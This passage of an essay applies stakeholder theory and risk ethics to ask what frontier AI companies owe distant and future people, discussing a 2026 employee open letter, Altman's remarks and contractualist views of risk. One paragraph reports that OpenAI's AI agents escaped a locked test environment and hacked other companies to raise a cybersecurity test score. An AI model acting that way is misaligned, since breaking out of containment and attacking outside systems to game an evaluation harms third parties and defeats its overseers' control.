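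Neville, Bell and Whitwell (2011), in *Stakeholder Salience Revisited*, try to repair the model without replacing it. According to Khurram and colleagues, they argue that urgency is irrelevant to deciding who is a stakeholder, that moral legitimacy is the only kind that should count, and that the attributes come in degrees. The second change matters most for the farmer. It excludes pragmatic legitimacy, which people earn by being useful to the firm and which Neville and colleagues think is just another name for utilitarian power. The farmer is of no use to the company, so she loses nothing by this exclusion. The first change helps the child, whose claim no longer has to be urgent for the child to qualify. But both changes concern who deserves to be called a stakeholder, and they don't prevent a manager from continuing to ignore the child.

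A defender of the original model can fairly say that critics are blaming it for behaviour it only describes. If managers do neglect the powerless, a theory that predicts this is a good theory, and a campaigner could use it to work out what a neglected group is missing. But people also use the model as a guide to what managers should do. Khurram and colleagues themselves call it "a powerful tool for identifying and prioritizing stakeholders". A manager who learns on a business course to rank stakeholders by power, legitimacy and urgency will conclude that the powerless deserve less of her time, when the research shows only that they get less. Bondy and Charles (2018), in *Mitigating Stakeholder Marginalisation with the Relational Self*, observe that better stakeholder engagement has tended to help those who were already somewhat powerful.

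The original authors anticipated some of this. In 1997 they admitted to "sweeping assumptions", made for clarity, that later work would have to revisit. They also stressed that attributes vary over time, even though their diagram treats them as present or absent. Three of them returned to the subject with a fourth colleague in *Stakeholder Identification And Salience After 20 Years* (Wood, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021), which sorted the most influential later papers, compared the issues of 1997 with those of the present, and mapped how the field had developed. They conclude that their analyses "robustly depict the impact" of the original article. The article surely had a large impact on scholars, but its theory could still be a poor guide for managers.

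### Insiders take up the claim

If the Exxon Valdez pattern holds, the farmer and the child need someone with power to adopt their cause. In July 2026, a large group of people with such power, employees of the leading AI companies, seemed to do so. They published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI might soon automate AI research and advance beyond "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing that research.

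The list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, when it came out on July 28, according to a copy saved that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. By August 2 Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, was quoting 1,324. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, passes on rough estimates that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's and DeepMind's. The estimates use LinkedIn for the size of each workforce.

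Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Dario Amodei, several of his Anthropic cofounders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Mitchell and colleagues' model separates claimants from managers, but here some of the claimants were the managers, so nobody had to win Amodei's attention. The signatories said they lacked a way to act on their worry without falling behind, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

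They made a mild request, for the option of a pause. Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" itself. The Decoder noted that they also disagreed with each other, and the comments Mowshowitz collected range from one employee who opposes stopping to another who thinks the world may soon urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development.

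Nate Soares of MIRI, an AI safety research institute, complained that the text understated the danger. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would not put out a statement about better commutes. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought it was about as strong as it could be without losing important names. In the model's terms, the organizers gave up some criticality to get more power and legitimacy, while the picketer has done the reverse. As a result, the text barely refers to the people at risk. It mentions "society at large" once and does not mention future people.

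### What the companies did next

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within about a day. OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic pointed out that its research from the previous month had already shown the need for such tools. Neither company promised in its endorsement to train or release anything differently. Anthropic's remark suggests that it held this view before its employees published theirs, so its endorsement is poor evidence that the employees changed its mind.

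OpenAI did pause some training that summer, but because of a security breach rather than as a concession. On July 21, a week before the statement, the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

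It's also hard to say whose interests the pause served. Hugging Face had already caught the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, so OpenAI faced a wronged company whose claim was legitimate, urgent and backed by the law. A firm that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation would have had good reason to stop and fix the problem, but so would a firm that cared about the farmer. We therefore can't tell from OpenAI's behaviour which motive it had.

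The US government was the clearest example that summer of an outsider changing the companies' plans. In the two months before the statement, Nolan reports, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and US officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government had coercive power, so it didn't need an open letter. But export controls are meant to serve American interests, and any benefit to a farmer in another country would be a side effect.

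Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September. An employee's main power over a company is his labour, and resigning uses all of it at once. Afterwards he has only normative power, which depends on whether people listen. People did listen to Coxon, while Hubinger, who agreed with him about the danger, kept his job and whatever influence came with it.

In a letter of September 4, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the state lawmakers who led the drafting of three AI safety laws described recent AI behaviour as "a warning shot to us all" and called on the companies to work together to pace development. Of the groups in this story, these lawmakers most closely resemble Alaska's government after the spill. But Alaska's government and the courts had legal power over Exxon, while the lawmakers' letter was only a request.

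By the end of the month the companies were warning about AI risk themselves, and Altman had addressed the UN Security Council. Coxon may not have been the reason, since Amodei had given his 25 percent estimate a year earlier and had signed the July statement. Experts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms for their own safety protocols. Company leaders' calls for legislation may have the same motives, though a company can want good publicity and still be right about the risk.

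The insiders are also less accountable than Alaska's government to the people they speak for. Residents of Prince William Sound could vote out a governor who settled too cheaply with Exxon. The farmer didn't choose Coxon or the July signatories, and without a formal proxy she can't replace them if they change their minds or take a better job.

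## Does a company owe fairness to people who never dealt with it?

Power and urgency may explain whom managers listen to, but they don't determine whom a company has obligations to. The business ethicist Robert Phillips argues that a company owes fairness to the people whose contributions it has accepted. This explains well why it owes something to its staff, but it does much less to explain why it would owe anything to the farmer abroad, who has given the company nothing.

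### From a car pool to a company

Phillips took the idea from political philosophy, where H. L. A. Hart sketched it in 1955 and John Rawls developed it in the 1960s as the duty of fair play. Suppose five colleagues share lifts to work and take turns driving. One of them rides for a month, then declines to drive when his turn comes. He never signed anything, but the others can reasonably feel cheated, because he took the lifts knowing that they depended on everyone driving. Someone who rides only on Fridays owes fewer turns driving than someone who rides every day.

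Rawls used the principle of fairness to discuss why citizens should obey the law, and Phillips applied it to companies in *Stakeholder Theory and A Principle of Fairness* (1997). Under the principle, a person or group that voluntarily accepts the benefits of a mutually beneficial scheme of cooperation has an obligation to cooperate "in proportion to the benefits accepted". The scheme must require sacrifice or contribution from those taking part, and it must be possible to free-ride by taking the benefits without contributing.

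The word "voluntarily" is there because of an objection by Robert Nozick. In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns to spend a day playing records and telling stories over it. Nozick thought you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes, even if you have enjoyed listening from your window, because people can't put you in their debt by giving you things you never asked for. Phillips borrows a test from the philosopher A. John Simmons, on which you accept a benefit only if you tried to get it and succeeded, or took it willingly and knowingly. By this test, the colleague in the car pool accepted his lifts, but the listener at the window probably didn't accept the music.

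A company accepts benefits in the same sense as the colleague, because it recruits employees and asks investors for money. Phillips (2004), in *Some Key Questions About Stakeholder Theory*, argues that a company itself, and not only the people in it, can owe fairness, because an organization that can bear legal obligations can bear moral ones too. He also argues that shareholders no more own the firm than anyone owns a church or a university. The firm still owes shareholders a good deal, usually in dividends or a higher share price, but it owes them this because they contribute to it, and their claim doesn't override everyone else's.

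The principle settles who owes fairness to whom, but not what they owe. In his 2003 book *Stakeholder Theory and Organizational Ethics*, Phillips leaves that to each organization's norms, and says all the parties to a norm should test it through discussion. He draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in open discussion. "Parties to the norm" sounds like a smaller group than everyone affected. If an AI company had a norm about how much risk to accept, Habermas's test would include the farmer in the discussion, while under Phillips's wording the contributors could apparently settle it among themselves.

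### An employee and a campaign group

A fitter has worked at a company's chemical plant for ten years. She is a *normative stakeholder*, meaning the company owes her a direct duty of fairness because it has accepted her contributions. A campaign group wants the plant closed and is organizing a boycott. The company has accepted nothing from the group and owes it no duty of fairness, but the fitter could lose her job because of the boycott. The group is a *derivative stakeholder*, which managers must consider only because it can help or harm the company and its normative stakeholders.

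In *Stakeholder Legitimacy* (2003), Phillips argues that the campaigners' legitimacy comes from the company's obligations to other people whom the boycott could affect, such as the fitter. If the boycott collapses, managers no longer have this reason to consider the campaigners. Mitchell and colleagues' model treats the campaigners' power as a source of salience in itself, whereas Phillips thinks it matters only because of its possible effect on others.

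Normative stakeholders come first, even though a manager may spend more time on other groups. Phillips compares the manager to a parent who spends more waking hours at work than with the family. That doesn't prove work matters more, since the job may be what supports the family. But a parent who goes from one work crisis to the next and never comes home may be confused about priorities, and so may a manager who spends year after year fighting campaigners and neglects the staff.

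Phillips also wants to define clearly who is not a stakeholder. He agrees with critics like Sternberg that the word "stakeholder" is meaningless if it covers everyone, and his principle at least limits who counts for a moral reason rather than to save managers' time.

His advice on dividing up influence is harder to accept for AI. He writes that the more a group contributes, the greater its voice and its share of the value created should be. At a frontier AI company, the biggest contributors are presumably investors, senior researchers, and suppliers of chips and computing power. Many of them would make money if the company moved faster. His rule would therefore give the most say over a catastrophic risk to the people who stand to gain most from taking it, even though the risk would fall on everyone alike.

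### How the five people fare

Investors, employees and paying users are normative stakeholders. Phillips usually counts local communities too, so a family downwind of a chemical plant probably qualifies, because the plant relies on their town's roads and schools.

The farmer has contributed nothing that an AI company has accepted. The principle as worded in Phillips's dissertation, *Stakeholder Theory, Organizational Ethics and a Principle of Stakeholder Fairness* (1997), excludes her even more plainly, because the obligations arise "among the participants in the co-operative scheme". She isn't a derivative stakeholder in her own right either, because she can't help or harm the company.

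The farmer's interests could still count indirectly. Phillips allows that activists who pursue a cause legitimate stakeholders care about may be "stakeholder proxies" and gain derivative status, even if nobody appointed them. Suppose many of an AI company's engineers worry about what its models could do to people like the farmer. The company owes those engineers fairness, so its managers have a reason to take the worry seriously and to listen to a campaign group that shares it. If the danger to the farmer doubled and the engineers noticed, they might push the company into a different decision. But if the company replaced them with engineers who didn't care, her interests would lose that influence, even though she was in just as much danger.

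A child born in 2090 can't be a normative stakeholder today, because the company can't have accepted contributions that nobody has yet made, even if the child grows up to work for it or buy from it. The child can't be a derivative stakeholder either, since no one born in 2090 can boycott, sue or praise a company in 2026. Engineers today may care about the child, and the company may owe those engineers a hearing, but the claim belongs to the engineers, and they can drop it.

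### Duties to strangers

Phillips still sees limits on what a company may do to the farmer, because stakeholder theory covers only part of morality and many duties and rights exist apart from it. For example, he denies that nature is a normative stakeholder, but he thinks a company may have a duty not to harm the natural environment unnecessarily. In his view, managers keep all their ordinary obligations when they take on the added ones of running an organization. Orts and Strudler drew much the same line in their 2002 article, *The Ethical and Environmental Limits of Stakeholder Theory*, but they present this limit as a weakness of the theory, while Phillips presents it as the theory's proper scope.

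A company's duty to be fair to its employees doesn't mean their claims always come before the farmer's. A restaurant owner owes her cooks their wages and perhaps something extra after a good year, neither of which she owes a passer-by. But she may not tip hot oil out of the window onto him to save the cooks an hour's work, however much they have contributed. His claim not to be burned outweighs their claim to an easier shift, and it doesn't depend on what he has done for the restaurant.

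If the farmer's claim is like the passer-by's, it is stronger than any claim an investor or employee has as a contributor, and it should rule out some of the company's options before managers start balancing stakeholders' interests.

Van de Ven (2005), in *Human rights as a normative basis for stakeholder legitimacy*, noticed that someone whose human rights give them an overriding claim on a company may, oddly, not count as one of its stakeholders. People believe that human rights override self-interest, which leaves companies little room to weigh such claims against their own interests or other stakeholders' claims. Yet on recent versions of stakeholder theory, a claim based solely on human rights doesn't make anyone a stakeholder.

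The farmer has less say than a contributor. Phillips thinks contributors should have some say in how the organization is managed, and the cooks can ask how often someone services the fryer, but the passer-by can't. This hardly matters when the wrong is as obvious as hot oil through a window, but no AI company plans to kill anyone, and people disagree about how big the risk is and how much is acceptable. Whether a company may impose any such risk on people who get nothing in return is itself a difficult question. On Phillips's theory, the farmer has a strong claim not to be killed but no claim to help decide how careful the company should be.

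Phillips, Judith Schrempf-Stirling and Harry Van Buren have since written about exploited people outside a firm's direct relationships. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, they argue that it is "understandable, but misguided" to say that stakeholder theory struggles with such people. They blame this criticism on a failure to spell out the theory's deeper foundations.

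The announcement of a talk by Phillips, *Essential Conversations in Business and Human Rights (BHR)* (2025), raised the question of whether it is safer to think of rights as bans on violating them than as duties to do something positive. The farmer isn't asking the company for a job or a share of its profits, but even a ban on killing her would require it to take expensive positive steps. It would have to test its models, guard them against thieves, and perhaps keep back one that it could have sold.

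### Two rival theories: rights and consent

Phillips's version is one of several moral foundations for stakeholder theory. *Normative stakeholder theory* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on 30 years of this work, lists Kantian, Rawlsian, Aristotelian, Habermasian and feminist approaches. The Kantian approach matters most for the farmer because it doesn't require her to have contributed anything.

Freeman's 1984 book gave a rather insecure place to people who are affected by a firm but have no influence on it. Bruce Langtry points out in *Stakeholders and the Moral Responsibilities of Business* (1994) that Freeman treated the "is affected by" half of his definition of a stakeholder as secondary. Freeman argued that groups with no influence on a firm 20 years earlier could influence it now, largely because the firm had ignored its effects on them, so a manager who monitored affected groups could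 anticipate trouble.

Four years later, William Evan and Freeman offered a moral reason instead. They started from Immanuel Kant's principle that we must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. They concluded that managers should run the firm for its stakeholders' benefit and owe them a fiduciary duty, like a trustee's. In a passing remark that Langtry quotes, they describe stakeholders as those who benefit from or are harmed by corporate actions, and "whose rights are violated or respected" by them. An AI catastrophe would harm the farmer and presumably violate her right to life, so she counts even though she has no power over the company. The child counts only if someone who doesn't exist yet can have rights.

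This includes the right people but gives managers an almost impossible job. A trustee is supposed to put the beneficiary's interests first, and a manager can't put first both an investor who wants an earlier release and a farmer who is safer with a later one. Langtry thinks the remark is a flawed definition in any case. He also argues that Evan and Freeman haven't shown why anyone should prefer their theory to what he calls a "tinged" stockholder theory, in which managers serve stockholders within moral limits. If one of those limits forbids endangering strangers, the farmer is just as safe without being a stakeholder. *Kantian Capitalism and the Stakeholder Model* objects that Freeman relies on the same moral foundation as the classic theory of the firm. If that is right, we can't decide from respect for persons alone whether a company should be run for its investors or for everyone.

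The other main variant adds consent. In 2001 Van Buren proposed combining a revised version of Phillips's principle with Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee's integrative social contracts theory. On that theory, people who consent to belong to an organization become obliged to follow its norms, so long as the norms don't violate a few basic, universal principles called hypernorms. Adding consent is useful because a worker with no other offers may contribute a great deal for terrible pay, so contribution alone doesn't show that the terms are fair.

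Consent in Donaldson and Dunfee's theory is the consent of members, and the farmer isn't one. Adding a requirement for that consent may get better terms for people who already deal with the company, but it doesn't make her a stakeholder. If an AI company needed the consent of everyone it puts in danger, she would have a veto, and so would everybody else on earth. The theory's hypernorms would protect her, since they surely include a ban on killing people, but that is again a duty the company owes to anyone. The child can't consent to anything until long after the decision.

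### Is training data a contribution?

A large part of the public might still qualify under Phillips's principle, because AI companies train their models on enormous quantities of text and images, much of it made by people who have never dealt with the companies. Someone who answered a question about leaking taps on a forum in 2011 may have helped to make a model that now answers such questions for paying customers.

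In *Data Agency Theory*, Ajmani, Stapleton and colleagues (2024) treat the use of such data as a matter of justice and compare procedures for obtaining people's consent. Their approach is closer to Van Buren's concern than to Phillips's. Phillips's principle is older than today's language models, so applying it to training data is an inference from its wording.

Some of the conditions are easy to meet. The company went looking for the text and got it, so it accepted the benefit by Simmons's test. Free-riding is clearly possible too, since the company can take the text and give the writer nothing.

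It is less clear that the forum writer has contributed in the right way. The 1997 principle requires only that whoever receives the benefit accepts it voluntarily. But Phillips says activists aren't normative stakeholders both because the organization has accepted no benefits from them and because they haven't voluntarily contributed to its cooperative scheme. The forum writer wrote voluntarily, but to help someone with a tap. That is a contribution only in the sense that the company took something useful, whereas a newspaper that licenses its archive to an AI company has contributed in both senses and is an ordinary supplier.

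The scheme must also be mutually beneficial. If the company gives writers something back, such as a free chatbot they value, it may owe them fairness as partners. If it only takes their work and undercuts their income, the scheme is arguably not mutually beneficial, and the principle doesn't apply. Strangely, the company would then owe them less fairness the worse it treated them. A defender of Phillips could say that taking people's work without return is a different wrong, closer to theft, which ordinary morality already forbids. That seems right, but then the writers' claim no longer rests on fair play.

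Suppose the writers' contribution does count. A company owes fairness in proportion to the benefits it has accepted, and each writer provided a tiny part of them. If someone wrote 10,000 of the ten trillion words in a training set, her share is one billionth. Even if the company made $50 billion and owed all of it to the writers, she would get $50, along with a billionth of the writers' say in what the company does.

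The people who wrote the training data have a much stronger claim as a group than as individuals. The company could have built its model without any one of them, but not without most of them. Phillips refers to how much a stakeholder *group* contributes, and on that reading the writers have a case for a voice comparable to the investors'. However, they have no union or chairman to speak for them, and many don't know they belong to the group.

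The argument would still select people without regard to the danger they face. The farmer would qualify if she had once posted advice about goats, but her neighbour who never went online would not, though both face the same danger. Jane Austen, whose novels are surely in the training data, would have a stronger claim than the child born in 2090, whom AI could still harm. Contribution is therefore a poor basis for deciding whose death a company should try to avoid, even if it may be a reasonable one for deciding who gets paid.

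## Is it fair to endanger people who get none of the benefits?

At worst, an AI company imposes a chance of killing the farmer, and it is harder to explain what is wrong with that than with killing her on purpose. Suppose the restaurant owner keeps a pan of hot oil on a wobbly shelf above the pavement instead of tipping it out of the window. Most days nothing falls. If she still wrongs the people who walk underneath, then danger alone can give someone a claim, and the farmer has a claim on the company even if she has never contributed anything to it.

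Nobody could live by a strict right not to be put in danger. It would ban driving, for example, because anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance of killing someone there, as the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out (Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*). The obvious fix is to set a threshold below which a probability is too small to violate anyone's rights. Robert Nozick saw that this is hard to justify. People who believe in a right against theft think it covers even a pin, and if they set no threshold for small harms, it's hard to see how they could set one for small probabilities. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, complains that work on which risks are compatible with people's rights has not got beyond philosophical sketches.

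### A skier and a farmer

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) starts by sorting people into three roles: those who bear a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. One person can have several roles, and some combinations are ethically problematic.

A skier who leaves the marked slope risks breaking her own leg, gets the fun, and makes the choice herself. Her friends may think her foolish, but she isn't being unfair to anyone, except perhaps the people who have to rescue her.

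One of Hansson's older examples is a polluting factory in Sweden. The factory's economic benefit to the Swedish population as a whole outweighs the harm its pollution does to health. But the neighbours bear all of the health risk and receive a much smaller share of the money. Standard risk analysis adds everyone's gains and losses into one total, which doesn't show that the factory is a bad deal for the neighbours.

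The farmer's position looks even worse, because she bears the risk of an AI catastrophe, has no part in the decision, and benefits only indirectly, if at all.

The head of an AI company has all three roles, like the skier. Unlike a factory owner who lives upwind, he would die in the catastrophe too. This is some reason to think he doesn't expect a catastrophe, but it doesn't make the arrangement fair to the farmer. Hansson says it makes a moral difference whether I risk my own life or somebody else's to earn a fortune for myself, and the head of an AI company risks both.

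Hansson proposes that everyone has a provisional right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override it only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can pass this test, because you and I endanger each other when we drive but are both better off than if nobody drove. The exchange must also be fair, so a company wouldn't meet Hansson's standard if it left the farmer a few dollars better off while its founders became billionaires by endangering her.

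### Who uses AI and who owns it

Most people in poor countries get little from AI directly. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 94 percent of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with 23 percent in low-income countries. In a 2025 World Bank working paper, Yan Liu, Jingyun Huang and He Wang estimated that 24 percent of internet users in high-income countries were using ChatGPT, compared with 5.8 percent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 percent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 percent in low-income countries.

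Multiplying the two sets of figures implies that more than one person in five used ChatGPT in the richest countries, and about one in 600 in the poorest. ChatGPT is only one product, and use has presumably spread since. But even if use in the poorest countries had grown tenfold, about 98 percent of people there would not be using it.

Ownership is even more concentrated. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation held about 26 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. Later share sales will have changed these numbers. The foundation's stated purpose is to benefit all of humanity, so the farmer might get something from its share, but she has no legal claim to it like the one a shareholder has to a dividend.

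### Could the benefits reach her anyway?

The usual reply is that people can benefit from AI without using it. A vaccine that AI helped design can save a child who never uses AI, and economic growth might raise the price a farmer gets for her crops. This reply is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much the farmer would gain and how likely she is to gain it.

Suppose AI has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing her within a decade, which is a hundredth of Hubinger's estimate. Suppose also that AI-designed medicines, if she could get them, would cut her chance of dying from anything else in that decade by one percentage point. The medicines would then need only about a 10 percent chance of reaching her to leave her no more likely to die than before.

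Hubinger's estimate puts the risk at more than 10 percent. To offset that, the medicines would have to cut her other risks of death by more than 10 percentage points, even if they were certain to reach her. They couldn't do so unless she already had a more than 10 percent chance of dying that decade, which a healthy woman of 40 almost certainly doesn't. So the reply is fairly strong if the risk is small, but it fails if the risk is as large as some insiders think.

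The calculation slightly understates AI's benefits to her, because it leaves out medicines that would help her in old age and growth that might pay for her children's schooling. But it is too favorable to AI in other ways, because it tests only whether she breaks even, while Hansson's condition requires a fair exchange, and because it leaves out her children, who would die in the same catastrophe.

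The danger and the benefits also reach her differently. An AI catastrophe would reach her without anyone having to deliver it, whereas a medicine needs a factory, a clinic and a price she can pay. Effective drug combinations for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996, and ten years later most Africans who needed them still couldn't get them. Mobile phones spread to poor countries much faster, and nobody knows whether AI's benefits will spread more like the phones or the drugs.

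A company that defends itself by predicting that the benefits will spread could also commit to delivering a certain share of them to non-users, and to holding back its next model if it fell short. That would give the farmer's interest real weight, not just the token weight it gets from a prediction.

### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon would ask whether the company can justify the risk to each person. On their view, an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allows it. They compare people's objections one by one and don't let many small gains outweigh one person's terrible loss. But they disagree about whether to judge a risk before the event or by its outcome.

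An example from Hansson shows the difference, although he uses it for another purpose. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The only available repairman can fix the leak, but he would have a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion. Or the factory can release the gas over 10,000 neighbours, each of whom would have a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the factory releases the gas.

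If we judge objections by the risk each person faces before the event (*ex ante*), the repairman has by far the strongest one, since no neighbour faces more than a 0.1 percent chance of death, so the factory should release the gas. If we judge them by outcomes (*ex post*), the repairman's objection no longer settles the matter, because somebody in the neighbourhood will almost certainly die, and that death is as bad as anything he could suffer.

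Both views have awkward results. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, notes that the first view makes irrelevant information about people's identities morally significant. If someone handed the factory manager a list of the ten neighbours who would die, each of them would have a stronger objection than the repairman, and the verdict would reverse even though the same number of people would die. The second view seems to forbid many useful things, such as large road networks, because they will kill someone. *The Luckless and the Doomed* still defends it as a viable option and looks for a way to avoid that problem. Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms that actually happen and the risks people have to live under.

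### When everyone dies or no one does

Extinction is an unusual case in this debate because a single event would kill everyone. Suppose each of eight billion people faces a one-in-1,000 risk of death. If the risks are independent, like the risks of separate car crashes, about eight million people will die. If the risk is one shared catastrophe, there is a 99.9 percent chance that nobody dies and a 0.1 percent chance that everybody does.

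The expected number of deaths and each person's chance of dying are the same in both cases. The cases are therefore equivalent if we consider only individual prospects before the event, but very different if we consider outcomes. Separate crashes will certainly kill some people, and others will have benefited from the roads where the victims died. A risk of extinction will probably lead to no deaths, and if it does, nobody will be left who is still benefiting at the victims' expense.

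This is a weak reason to think extinction is easier to justify than road deaths, because it would be very strange if a company could improve its moral position by making sure its accidents killed everyone. The company also treats the farmer unfairly in the more likely case, where everyone lives, because it risked her life and kept most of the benefits.

*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* argues that risks with equal expected deaths can differ in how anyone could justify them. Contractualists think we owe justifications to actual people, so the article gives priority to standpoints that we know belong to someone. This is hard to apply to extinction because we don't know whether there will be any victims, even though the farmer is an actual person who can say now that she would be among them. No particular driver can say that about next year's road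 deaths.

Hansson gives another reason for treating the two cases differently. Minimizing expected deaths makes sense for seat belts, he argues, because there are so many accidents that luck evens out. If the forecast is 300 deaths a year with compulsory belts and 400 without, the rule will actually save about 100 people a year. Luck can't even out this way for a catastrophe such as nuclear war or extinction by AI, however many other decisions we make.

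A risk of one in 1,000, a hundredth of Hubinger's estimate, isn't tiny either. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed thresholds for when a lethal risk starts to matter are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that thresholds above one in 10,000 are hard to find. One in 1,000 is ten times that. An AI company therefore can't defend itself to the farmer by saying that the risk is too small to worry about, unless it has good evidence that Hubinger's estimate is more than 1,000 times too high.

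The hardest objection for the farmer to answer comes from a dying cancer patient. Suppose faster AI development would give her a 5 percent better chance of survival. Before the outcome is known, she stands to lose more from a delay than the farmer does from a one-in-1,000 risk. Contractualists don't add up different people's objections, so hers would outweigh those of all eight billion people. Most of us would then want the number of people affected to count. If the risk is above 10 percent, the farmer has the stronger objection even if that number doesn't count.

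### "Some bad things"

In October 2026 Sam Altman told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening", such as hacks, scams and misuse, in return for AI's benefits and for people having agency. He thought people would do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with the technology. He would accept "bounded risks" that we understand, but not "the really catastrophic risk" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). He also rejected the idea that one lab should hold the technology and share out the gains, calling it "a completely unacceptable trade-off" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*).

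It would be wrong to quote Altman as accepting a gamble on extinction, because he had said in September that no gamble with humanity is OK (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’* (Sunil, 2026) adds that he called a 10 percent risk of AI killing people by the end of the decade unacceptable and insisted that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not.

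Even bounded risks raise a question of fairness, because a scammer can use a cloned voice to rob someone who has never used AI. Altman's argument is weakest for the farmer, who gets neither the benefits nor the agency that make it strongest for users. It also requires somebody to judge which risks are bounded, and it isn't obvious that OpenAI understands the risks well enough to do that, since Altman himself has said that no lab has solved alignment.

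A month earlier, on September 4, the philosopher Émile Torres had argued against letting companies judge. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres argues that AI companies are building an extremely dangerous technology without people's consent, and calls this tyranny. If the head of a fertilizer company in Toronto announced a new compound that might spontaneously explode and kill everyone in North America, Torres suggests, the authorities would scramble to arrest him.

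Torres overstates some of the evidence. The essay gives Amodei's 25 percent as the chance that AI kills everyone, but the figure also covered other very bad outcomes. The surveys it cites to show that the public would vote to stop AI are largely about Americans, many of them unhappy with AI at work, so we can't infer from them what a farmer in another country would choose. But the fertilizer example doesn't depend on this evidence. We wouldn't let the company go ahead just because its chief executive sincerely thought the risk was acceptable.

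After Altman's remark, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) similarly complained that nobody had elected Altman to make this choice. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected to "a handful of tech oligarchs" making it for everyone else. Elections would help Americans more than they would help the farmer, who can't vote in them.

### Consent from eight billion people

The company could in theory ask everyone for consent, but at one person per second this would take more than 250 years. The bigger problem is that somebody might refuse. Hansson points out that if a risk needs everyone's actual consent, everyone has a veto. Neighbors could stop each other from driving through town or heating their houses with coal. With AI, the farmer could veto the next model, and the cancer patient could veto a delay because waiting is dangerous for her.

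Some philosophers therefore ask what people *would* agree to under fair conditions. Hansson doubts that this works for risk either, because reasonable people follow different rules when they face uncertainty. One person puts avoiding the worst outcome above almost everything else, while another chooses the option with the best average outcome. They would give different answers about AI even if they agreed on every probability, and nobody has shown how they could reach a consensus.

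That leaves representation. In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. Torres says OpenAI never did this and calls the statement a lie, though outsiders couldn't tell a lie from a plan that OpenAI later dropped. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Unlike an American election, it could include farmers from other countries. The farmer herself would almost certainly not be a member, so she still wouldn't have consented, but people in her position would have had a say in how much danger she faces.

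## Can people who do not yet exist have a stake?

Even a citizens' assembly on AI with farmers from every continent couldn't include a child born in 2090. Business ethicists faced the problem of absent parties long before AI companies existed, because companies were damaging the environment. They argued first about nature and then about future generations.

### Rivers and grandchildren

Most definitions of a stakeholder cover only human beings. Starik (1995) argued in *Should trees have managerial standing?* that managers could extend the concept to the natural environment. In 2004 Driscoll and Starik went further and called nature the "primary and primordial" stakeholder of the firm. They thought it had power, legitimacy and urgency, the three attributes in Mitchell and colleagues' model. No company can physically survive without nature (a paper mill that uses up its river has to close),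 and the world's scientists vouch for nature's claims.

A mill also needs roads and electricity, though, and nobody calls the power grid a stakeholder. Phillips and Reichart object in *The Environment as a Stakeholder?* that if nature qualifies because it is part of a firm's surroundings, so does everything else there. Under Phillips's principle of fairness, the river isn't a stakeholder. Managers must still consider it if the mill's workers or neighbours care about it, and managers may also have moral reasons outside stakeholder theory to protect it. This keeps the list of stakeholders short, but the river's protection depends partly on other people's feelings. If the neighbours give up fishing, the managers have less reason to keep the water clean, although the pollution is just as bad.

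In *The Ethical and Environmental Limits of Stakeholder Theory*, Orts and Strudler argue that nature can't be a stakeholder because it has no mind and no needs in the human sense. That objection doesn't apply to future people, since a child born in 2090 will have both. But Driscoll and Starik's argument from power doesn't support counting that child as a stakeholder, because the child has no power over a company in 2026.

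### A duty that runs one way

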